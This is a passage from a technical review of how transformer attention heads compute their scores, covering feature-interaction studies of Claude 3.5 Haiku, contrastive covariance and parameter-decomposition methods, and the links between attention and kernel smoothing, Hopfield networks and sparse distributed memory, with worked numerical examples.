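*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Mary Sue, and the text later ends at "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Two feature matches raise the attention score between the last "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the last "Mary" matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature on "Sue", and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on one token matches the same feature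 on the other.

The table shows how such a score could add up, using invented numbers. Each feature's strength is in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two strengths and the pair's coefficient.

| Query side | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" (1.5) | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 6.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

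The score for "Sue" is 8.1. Suppose the text also mentions a neighbour called Mary Jones and another aunt called Sally. "Jones" has only the first key-side feature, so it scores 5.7, and "Sally" has only the second, so it scores 2.4. After the softmax, "Sue" gets about 11 times the weight of "Jones" and about 300 times the weight of "Sally". Unlike a dictionary lookup, which requires the key to equal the query, this head adds to a token's score for each property that matches.

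The table also shows that the head compares two properties separately. If it compared only one, the contributions would form a matrix of rank 1, and the products along its two diagonals would be equal. Here they are 12 and −0.12. Kamath and colleagues likewise found no strong contributions from cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", and concluded that the rank is at least 2.

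In practice, the features come from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each vector imperfectly. The full expansion includes extra terms for the reconstruction error and for the bias, a constant part of each vector, so that the parts add up to the exact score. Friedman and colleagues started from a similar sum over feature pairs when they extracted rules from GPT-2 small.

### Several matches for Aunt Sally

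Anthropic had previously traced how features in the model influence one another while holding the attention patterns fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the trace showed "Sally" features at the first mention making "Sally" more likely as the next word. The trace is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

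Kamath and colleagues first worked out which heads carried the influence between two features. For each head, they multiplied the attention weight by the effect of the OV matrix on the two features and by the strengths of those features. They then listed the feature pairs that contributed to those heads' attention scores. The scores combined two effects, one that increased attention to any name and one that increased attention to the names of aunts and uncles.

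To test this, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to compute keys, and left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because later heads begin to attend when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

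An earlier set of heads had moved the information about aunts to "Sally". In the standard account of induction, a head moves such information by attending to the previous token. The earlier heads' scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work, so the analysis doesn't explain how the model would choose between two aunts.

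Later heads can match on still more abstract properties. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's OV matrix then makes another line break more likely by simple copying, as in ordinary induction.

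### Changing what the head carries

Attention heads can also transform the information they read, whereas a lookup table returns a stored value unchanged. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a French request for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model outputs "grand" (large). A limited set of heads attends to "petit" and turns features for "small" into features for "large".

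The scores of these heads depend partly on "opposite" features on the query side. Suppressing those features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

The feature pairs explain only why these heads attend to the tokens they do. A researcher has to examine the heads' OV matrices separately to learn what they will output for other adjectives.

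### Favouring correct answers whatever the query

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it correctly chose B (1945). The heads responsible attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score came from pairing this feature with the query-side bias, which is present for any text. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any text, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

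A dictionary has no equivalent of this, because none of its entries can have an advantage over the others before there is a query. In this head, the model has already done much of the computation needed to produce the answer by the time it computes the key.

To check the mechanism, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to the tokens of A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully explain how the model produced this feature. The model seemed to combine features for "1945" with features for the end of the war, but reconstruction errors prevented them from tracing the rest.

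Luger and colleagues later studied the answer-selecting head on a much wider range of text. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also responded when the model was about to label the sentiment of a passage or continue a dialogue between two speakers. Its key matrix mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream.

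Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, helping the model repeat something it has already marked as relevant. They aren't fully convinced, because they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

### Attention to things that don't match

Kamath and colleagues found that when the model had to say whether bananas are yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another group did so if they didn't. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

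| Colour in the question | Effect on the first group's scores | Effect on the second group's scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Red | Lower | Higher | No |

The two groups of heads turn information from "banana" into different features, one for plausible properties and one for statements that don't fit. In the yellow version, the researchers added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one on the query side. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of even one of these heads also changed the answer. Changing a no to a yes took a stronger intervention than changing a yes to a no.

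The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The query at "23" contained a feature for numbers that go up in fives, which raised the first group's scores at "5" and lowered them at "6". As far as the researchers could tell, this helps the model judge the sum without first calculating the answer.

The result of the comparison lies in which heads attend to "banana", since "banana" is the same in both questions. Someone using the lookup picture would look for the answer in the returned value instead.

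Luger and colleagues found a more general preference for mismatches in another head. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After subtracting averages, they found that a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to the keys of foreign ones (+0.01). In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reversed the relation.

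On ordinary text, the head was harder to interpret. In one passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had added Zambian features to the residual stream. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The feature pairs revealed a connection that the tokens alone did not show, although the researchers think they have found only part of what this head does.

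### Competition between positions

A position's attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own, so fully explaining one score doesn't explain the weight. In the invented example, "Sue" scores 8.1. If another position scores 10, "Sue" can get at most 13% of the weight, even though its own score is still 8.1.

Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. Nearly a year later, Luger and colleagues still studied one pair of positions at a time. They point out that a head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, by scoring A higher. An explanation of the score at B would miss this rule. The distractors that Friedman and colleagues found are competitors of this sort.

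*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to include competition by working from the weights. It scores every feature as a query against every feature as a key, then applies a softmax across the keys. This identifies features that concentrate their attention on a few others and features that attract a lot of attention. But the competition is simulated, because in a real text the softmax runs over only the positions in that text, each of which has many features at once.

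Explaining individual examples also doesn't give a general rule for what a head does. One head studied by Luger and colleagues connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Judging by the feature pairs, it should work for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested different years, it attended strongly only for those up to 1986. The same head also joins the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one, so a name based on one prompt would miss two of its three functions.

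### Separating habits from matches

Some of a head's attention has little to do with the particular query. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates this part by splitting each vector into an average and a remainder. The average $\mu_i$ is the mean vector at position $i$ over many texts, and the remainder $\delta_i$ is whatever is specific to the present text:

$$x_i = \mu_i + \delta_i$$

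Leaving out the scaling and some constant terms, the score becomes

$$\mu_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mu_j + \mu_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\delta_j + \delta_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mu_j + \delta_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\delta_j$$

The first term depends only on the two positions, so it shows whether a head favours nearby tokens or spreads its attention over the whole text. The second is a preference for certain key tokens, whatever the query. The third makes some query tokens score higher with every key. This effect is usually about the same at every key position, so it mostly disappears in the softmax. Only the last term depends on a match between the particular query and key.

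Suppose the four terms have these values at three positions:

| Term | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average query, average key | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average query, specific key | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific query, average key | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Specific query, specific key | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Attention weight | 5% | 94% | 2% |

The match sends nearly all the weight to position 2. If the query had matched nothing, the last term would be zero everywhere, the scores would be 7, 5 and 6, and position 1 would get 67% of the weight. When a lookup fails, a softmax head therefore distributes its weight according to its standing preferences. The lookup analogy covers only the matching term, so it leaves these preferences out. An attention sink is an extreme case of one.

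The paper then breaks the matching term into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues do. The features come from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for several layers. In the paper's example, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. If this is typical, a short list of pairs might approximate a head well.

The work on attention is an unfinished part of a larger project that uses features to write short mathematical proofs about a model's performance, and it doesn't yet cover the OV matrix. The split also depends on the texts used to compute the averages. For example, a feature that appears in almost every program would count as average in a collection of code but as specific in a collection of novels.

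### Finding a feature by comparing matches with mismatches

Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, and their features may not be the ones that a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, propose a method that needs no training. The researcher chooses a property and collects many queries, each with two keys. One key matches the query on that property and the other doesn't, while everything else stays the same on average. The method then computes

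$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_{+}^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_{-}^{\top}\right]$$

Here $q\,k^{\top}$ is the table you get by multiplying every number in the query by every number in the key, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples, and the plus and minus signs mark the matching and non-matching keys.

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is a sign, +1 or −1, which should match, and the second has nothing to do with it. In the matching examples, the two signs always multiply to 1, and in the others to −1. The second numbers contribute the same amount, $m$, to both averages, so they cancel:

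$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & m\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & m\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

With only the matching property left, Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by importance. They count how many pairs are needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size. This count is the estimated rank, the number of dimensions the head uses to compare the property.

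They tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. A single attention head received 16 vectors, each containing two hidden codes and one of ten labels. It also received a selector containing the same two codes as one of those vectors, but mixed using different matrices. The head had to find the matching vector and return its label. In most versions, the trained heads were 99% accurate.

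When both codes fit into the head's query vectors, the method recovered their correct ranks. In a head with 16 numbers per query, for example, the first code had three signs and the second had five. Along the directions recovered for the first code, queries and keys lay at the eight corners of a cube, one for each combination of three signs. Swapping both codes between the correct vector's key and another vector's key moved all the attention to the other vector. Swapping the same number of random directions had much less effect.

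The method estimated the ranks wrongly when the codes together needed more dimensions than the head had. A head with eight numbers per query can't store two six-part codes separately, so it stored them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Lee and colleagues don't know how often this happens in real models. Even with enough dimensions, the heads treated the parts of a code as separate features, so the property a researcher chooses may not be the unit the model uses.

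In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they first studied heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or vehicles. Each of five categories had rank 1, which gave a five-dimensional space. The largest difference in that space was between queries and keys in general, but in the next two directions, queries lined up with keys of the same category. Liu and colleagues had found a similar offset between queries and keys.

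Swapping the category directions between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so these heads must also use other features.

Lee and colleagues next studied prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and end with a question about where one object is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown that models answer such questions partly by using the order of the objects and partly by using their names. Lee and colleagues found where some heads store these two kinds of information. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and names usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information between two keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

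Because the score is linear in the query, they could also divide each score into a part from order, a part from names and a remainder. In their example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the name part favoured another. These errors would be easy to miss in the final attention weights. The remainder showed that the two features did not fully account for the scores. They ran the same interventions on category and box heads in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

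This method can show that a key, which the lookup analogy treats as one object, has several parts, and how many dimensions each part takes up. It can only find properties that someone thought to look for. It gives some support to the claim that matching queries and keys are alike, but only within a few directions and after allowing for the offset. The mismatched countries and cities show that this isn't true of every head.

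### One computation in several heads

All the methods so far examine one head at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke up a model's weights instead of its vectors, without assuming that each head does a separate job. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how strongly the residual stream points in one direction, then outputs a fixed vector scaled by that measurement. The researchers train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. The rest must be removable in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible. This requirement makes the method less likely to produce a neat explanation that leaves out something the model uses.

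A piece of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can extend across all the heads in a layer. If query piece $m$ reads direction $r_m$ and writes $p_m^h$ in head $h$, and key piece $n$ reads $e_n$ and writes $g_n^h$, then the score is

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m,n} (r_m\cdot x_i)\,\left(p_m^h\cdot R_{j-i}\,g_n^h\right)\,(e_n\cdot x_j)$$

The first factor is how active the query piece is at position $i$, and the last is how active the key piece is at position $j$. The middle factor is how strongly the two interact in this head at this distance.

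In layer 1 of this model, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention weight on the previous token, but most of the other heads also attend somewhat to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one pair, query piece 316 and key piece 329.

Both features are active on almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%). They interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. When a pair is always active, the first and last factors (the two activities) vary much less than usual, so the pair's contribution depends mainly on distance. Suppose the activities are 2 and 1, and the middle factor is 3 for the previous token, 1 for the token before that and −0.5 further back. Before scaling, the pair then contributes 6, 2 and −1, whatever the words are. This is much like the average-query, average-key term in the four-part split.

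The researchers then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other piece made no distinguishable difference to the average pattern. Subtracting only the interaction between 316 and 329 also eliminated the attention to recent tokens in individual prompts. A single mechanism therefore produces this behaviour in several heads.

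The heads seem to collect different information from the recent tokens, possibly because one head can read only a small part of a vector and several together can pass on more of it. The evidence is that the parts of the residual stream their OV matrices read overlap about as much as random parts would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

Query piece 316 also works with key piece 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Nearly every head in the layer takes part, but heads differ in how far back they attend most strongly. One head therefore contributes to several behaviours that it shares with other heads. Someone who explains each head as a separate lookup would mistake parts of one mechanism for several mechanisms.

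More specific pairs do resemble lookups. Query piece 308 is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and key piece 218 is active on "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", mostly in one head. But the pair is error-prone and can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case of a feature spread over several heads in a real large language model. They were looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. Attention to the previous token doesn't qualify, because it is visible in each head separately. The model is also very small. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet studied how the pieces interact between attention layers, or how later layers use what these heads collect.

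### Comparing quantities by rotating curves

A feature can vary by degree, and comparing two quantities is different from finding a matching key. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published online in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, with no information about their length on the page.

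In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line already has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop, so the model predicts a line break. In a similar sentence about tin, the next word fits and the model writes it.

The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far in the line, each active over a range such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, and together the features trace a smooth curve through the residual stream. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. A similar curve at each line break represents the width of the line that just ended.

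Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. The query comes from the current count and the key from the width stored at an earlier line break. In the residual stream, the directions for the two quantities are most similar when the numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the highest similarity is close to 1 and occurs when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

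A circle gives a simplified version of how this works. Place the count $c$ and the width $k$ on a circle at an angle of $\theta$ per character, and let the head rotate one of them by $\varepsilon$ characters. Their dot product is then proportional to

$$\cos\left(\theta\,(k - c - \varepsilon)\right)$$

This is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. It depends only on the difference between width and count, so the same head works for lines of any width.

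A single number for each quantity would not be enough, because a dot product could then only multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 gives 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left.

One circle isn't precise enough either, because at 2° per character, an error of one character lowers the score by only about 0.06%. Designers of hand-built addresses on a circle solve this problem with a large multiplier. The model's curve instead ripples through several dimensions, which puts more distance between neighbouring counts without making the vectors longer.

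The model also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its outputs for the two are similar. The outputs of three heads add up to a curve that separates all the distances that matter. In the model's late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

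Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the vectors that represents the count with its average value for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed as expected. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They also found that they could disrupt the model's prediction by inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, without changing the length of the line. "@@" marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code, and some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@". Inserting it drew their attention away from the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly those used in code or as separators.

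The lookup analogy can't describe a match that means "slightly less than", or a result that depends on how much several heads attend to the same position. The geometric account describes both. It also replaces many feature pairs with one rotation, which is easier to understand than a long table of interactions between ranges such as "35 to 50 characters" and "40 to 60 characters".

But finding the curves took a lot of work. The researchers first tried to locate the counts directly and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or where. They found the clues they needed in the features. The approach works well for easily measured quantities, such as line length, but would be much harder to apply to something like politeness. Several parts of the task also remain unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of earlier lines and handles words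 made of several tokens.

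## Similarity and soft retrieval: kernel smoothing and associative memory

Explaining a head through its features takes a lot of work, and the explanation usually applies only to that head. Two older ideas, kernel smoothing and associative memory, describe the weighted average that every softmax head computes, whatever its features. Kernel smoothing is the statistical method that Shalizi recognised in the attention formula. Associative memory comes from research on how networks of neurons might store patterns and recall them from partial cues.

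### Attention as kernel smoothing

Suppose we know the sizes and prices of several flats and want to estimate the price of another flat from its size. We could copy the price of the flat closest in size, or average the prices of the five closest. But a plain average gives a flat that is 1 square metre larger the same influence as one that is 20 square metres larger. In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed averaging all the known outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs are similar to the new one. For known inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, the estimate at a new input $x_o$ is

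$$\hat{y}(x_o) = \sum_i \frac{K(x_i, x_o)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_o)}\, y_i$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. In Shalizi's definition, it is never negative and is largest when the two inputs are equal. Attention has the same formula with different names:

| Kernel smoothing | Attention |
|---|---|
| New input | Query |
| Known inputs | Keys |
| Known outputs | Values |
| Kernel | Exponential of the attention score |
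| Kernel divided by its total | Attention weight |
| Estimate | Weighted average of the values, before $W_O$ |

Each head in a layer is a separate smoother with its own kernel. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) was apparently the first paper to describe attention as kernel smoothing. Its version also includes a filter that determines which positions a query can attend to, which in a decoder is the causal mask.

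Splitting attention up this way let Tsai and colleagues change one part at a time. They trained models to translate German into English and to predict Wikipedia text, using four kernels, each with either separate matrices for queries and keys or one shared matrix. Higher BLEU scores and lower perplexity are better.

| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
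|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Dot product squared | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential of dot product | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Exponential of minus squared distance | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Training never converged with the plain dot product, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that negative values were the cause. Weights of 3 and −2 sum to 1, but the average of 10 and 20 with those weights is −10. The kernel in the last row depends only on the distance between query and key, as many kernels in statistics do, and it worked about as well as the transformer's kernel.

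In the 2019 tests, sharing a matrix between queries and keys made little difference, but Kayyam and colleagues later found that it raised perplexity by 4.9%. The results differ possibly because the language models in the 2019 tests kept a separate, asymmetric term for position.

How the models encoded position mattered more than the choice between the last two kernels. Multiplying a kernel for content by a kernel for position gave a perplexity of 24.28. Adding position to each token's vector, as in the original transformer, gave 30.97, which was no better than leaving position out (30.92). A decoder without position encoding still gets some information about order, because the causal mask lets later tokens attend to more of the text. In all eight comparisons, the models did slightly better when the values contained no position information. Rotary encoding, which came two years later, also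 keeps position information out of the values.

### Does a high score mean similarity?

Suppose a head has this QK matrix, and two tokens have the vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are

$$x^{\top}W_{QK}\,y = 1, \qquad y^{\top}W_{QK}\,x = 0, \qquad x^{\top}W_{QK}\,x = 0$$

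So $x$ scores 1 on $y$, but $y$ scores 0 on $x$, and $x$ scores 0 on itself. If both positions are visible, the query at $x$ puts 73% of its weight on $y$ and 27% on $x$, while the query at $y$ divides its weight equally. An ordinary kernel would give the same score in both directions and score identical inputs highest. But a head that attends from verbs to their subjects needs scores like these.

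Even without learned matrices, the exponential of a dot product can break the second rule, because a vector can score higher with a longer vector than with an identical one. For example, the exponential is $e$ for the inputs 1 and 1, but $e^2$ for 1 and 2.

One reply is that smoothing needs only weights that are positive and sum to 1, however they are computed. Tsai and colleagues use the word "kernel" loosely, acknowledging that a kernel in the strict sense must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which roughly means that it behaves like a dot product between representations of its two inputs. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric kernel, including those that are not positive semi-definite.

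This reply is correct, but it makes the description less informative. If the kernel can be almost any weighting function, we learn from describing attention as kernel smoothing that a head averages, but very little about which tokens get the weight.

The ordinary notion of similarity does apply when every query and key has length 1, because the score then depends only on how close the query is to the key, as in the nearest-vector task that Amsel and colleagues studied. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) shows that in this case, softmax attention is exactly a Nadaraya-Watson smoother with a bell-shaped kernel. Some transformers rescale their queries and keys to length 1 because this makes training more stable.

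Even then, the similarity is between a query and a key, and not between the two tokens. One way to get the QK matrix above is with $W_Q = (1\;\;0)$ and $W_K = (0\;\;1)$. The query at $x$ and the key at $y$ are then both the number 1. They are identical, although $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular. (Other matrices with the same product would give a query of 10 and a key of 0.1.)

### What "just smoothing" leaves out

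Shalizi doesn't think describing attention as kernel smoothing makes language models less impressive. Many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years, and none built anything comparable.

In the flats example, the sizes and prices are given, and the statistician chooses only the kernel. In a transformer, training determines the kernel, the inputs and the outputs together. The model also smooths repeatedly, and each layer works with vectors that earlier layers have changed. An induction head, for example, depends on copying by an earlier head. The smoothing formula is the same whether or not that copying has happened.

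Kernel smoothing also differs from attention because it estimates a true value, such as the price a flat eventually sells for, that a statistician can compare with the estimate. An attention head's output has no true value to compare it with, so theorems about how quickly a smoother approaches the truth don't directly apply.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, calculate how much the learned weights matter in a simplified setting. Each input is random noise plus a signal that points in one direction, and the target is the strength of the signal. They treat attention as an asymmetric kernel, with fixed weights that determine how it compares inputs, and calculate how well a linear readout of its output can fit the targets. When the inputs are only noise, attention generally fits the targets worse than linear regression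 on the raw inputs. When there is a signal, the disadvantage disappears, and attention can do better, particularly if its weights line up with the signal.

### Recall from a partial cue

An associative memory finds an item by its content and can work from a partial or noisy cue. Hopfield networks, introduced in 1982, are the classic example. They store binary patterns and repeatedly update a starting pattern until it settles, ideally on the stored pattern closest to where it started. A classic network with $d$ units can hold only about $0.138d$ random patterns, even if small errors are allowed.

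Later researchers increased this capacity by changing how strongly the network favours close matches. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended one of these designs from binary to continuous numbers. If the stored patterns are $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and the current state is $\xi$, their update is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i\,x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\,x_j\cdot\xi)}$$

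where $\beta$ sets how sharp the weights are. Suppose the network has stored (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the first pattern with its second half missing. The dot products are 2 and 0. With $\beta = 2$, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the new state is (1, 0.964, 1, 0.964). A second update gives (1, 0.999, 1, 0.999). The network has filled in the missing half.

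The update comes from an energy function, which assigns a number to every state. Leaving out constants, it is

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i \exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi) + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi$$

The first term is low when the state matches a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. Repeated updates lower the energy until it settles. Where the slope of the energy is zero, the state equals the softmax average of the patterns, so another update leaves the state unchanged.

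The Hopfield update corresponds to attention if the state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. However, the update returns a mixture of the same patterns it searched, like the memory in *Neural Turing Machines*, while attention returns a mixture of values. Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix, which gives values computed from the keys. They then replace these with the values that a transformer computes directly from the residual stream. This replacement matters because an induction head has to return a token that its key may not contain.

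A Hopfield network can also keep updating until it settles, while an attention layer does only one update. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one is typically enough if the pattern is well separated from the others. The separation of a pattern $x_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i}\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

For a cue close enough to the pattern, the error shrinks in proportion to $(N-1)\,e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$. The same dependence on gap and number of entries determines when attention behaves like an exact lookup.

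They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of components $d$. For one of their example settings, with 75 components, the formula guarantees only about 11 patterns, and the number rises by roughly a third for every four components added. In attention, this capacity limits how many keys a query can distinguish, but not how many the model can keep, since the cache stores each key separately.

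If several patterns are similar, the network may settle on an average of them, and if no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of all. Ramsauer and colleagues used this behavior to classify heads in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They counted how many positions it took to reach 90% of a head's attention weight. In the lower layers, many heads needed more than half of the positions in the text. In the middle layers, some heads needed at most 1/32 of them and others needed between 1/8 and 1/2. In the last layers, most heads needed between 1/32 and 1/8.

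So these heads mostly averaged, although attention has the form of a memory that can retrieve single items. Even the sharpest group could include a head that spreads its weight over 16 positions in a text of 512. The counts also don't show whether a head has found a match or has put its weight on an attention sink.

### A memory spread over many neurons

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, stores each item in many places. An item has an address of $n$ binary digits, and each of the model's neurons has a fixed address of the same kind. Writing an item adds it to every neuron whose address differs from the item's in at most $d$ digits. Reading averages the contents of all neurons whose addresses are within $d$ digits of the query.

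An item therefore counts once for every neuron that is close to both its address and the query. The closer the address is to the query, the more neurons they share. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that this overlap falls roughly exponentially with distance, at least for the nearby items that matter most. Dividing each overlap by the total therefore approximates a softmax, provided that queries and keys have length 1 and the multiplier $\beta$ suits the reading distance. A smaller reading distance corresponds to a larger $\beta$, which means reading from fewer items.

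Bricken and Pehlevan checked whether trained models meet these conditions by comparing the models' multipliers, $\beta$, with those of memories tuned for different purposes, such as storing as many items as possible or tolerating noisy queries. Transformers with normalised queries and keys learn $\beta$ during training, so it can be read directly from the model. In models trained on five translation tasks, $\beta$ was between 10 and 25, within the range of the tuned memories.

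GPT-2 does not normalise its queries and keys, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to estimate an effective $\beta$ from the largest attention score in each head. They ran eight texts through the small and large versions, which have 117 million and 774 million parameters. The estimates ranged from 3 to 71, but almost all were between 3 and 12. They treat these estimates as lower bounds, because a few texts may not contain the best possible match for every head.

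The results are compatible with the theory but provide little support for it. The tuned values cover a wide range and assume random addresses, whereas the keys of a trained model are not random. A kernel smoother with the same $\beta$ would also have produced the same numbers.

The theory also assumes that all value vectors have the same length. In GPT-2, many tokens with little attention weight had long value vectors, so they could still dominate the average. When Bricken and Pehlevan trained a GPT-2 model with normalised value vectors, its performance didn't change.

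### How stored items interfere

Softmax attention has to keep every key and value. Linear attention saves memory by using the dot product of query and key as the weight, without the exponential. The sum can then be rearranged:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q = M q$$

The matrix $M$ stays the same size however long the text is. To store another key-value pair, the model adds $v\,k^{\top}$ to $M$. Most recent versions don't divide by the sum of the weights, because doing so made training unstable.

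The disadvantage is that the entries mix. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 10 and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 20. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Querying with the first key returns

$$10\times 1 + 20\times 0.6 = 22$$

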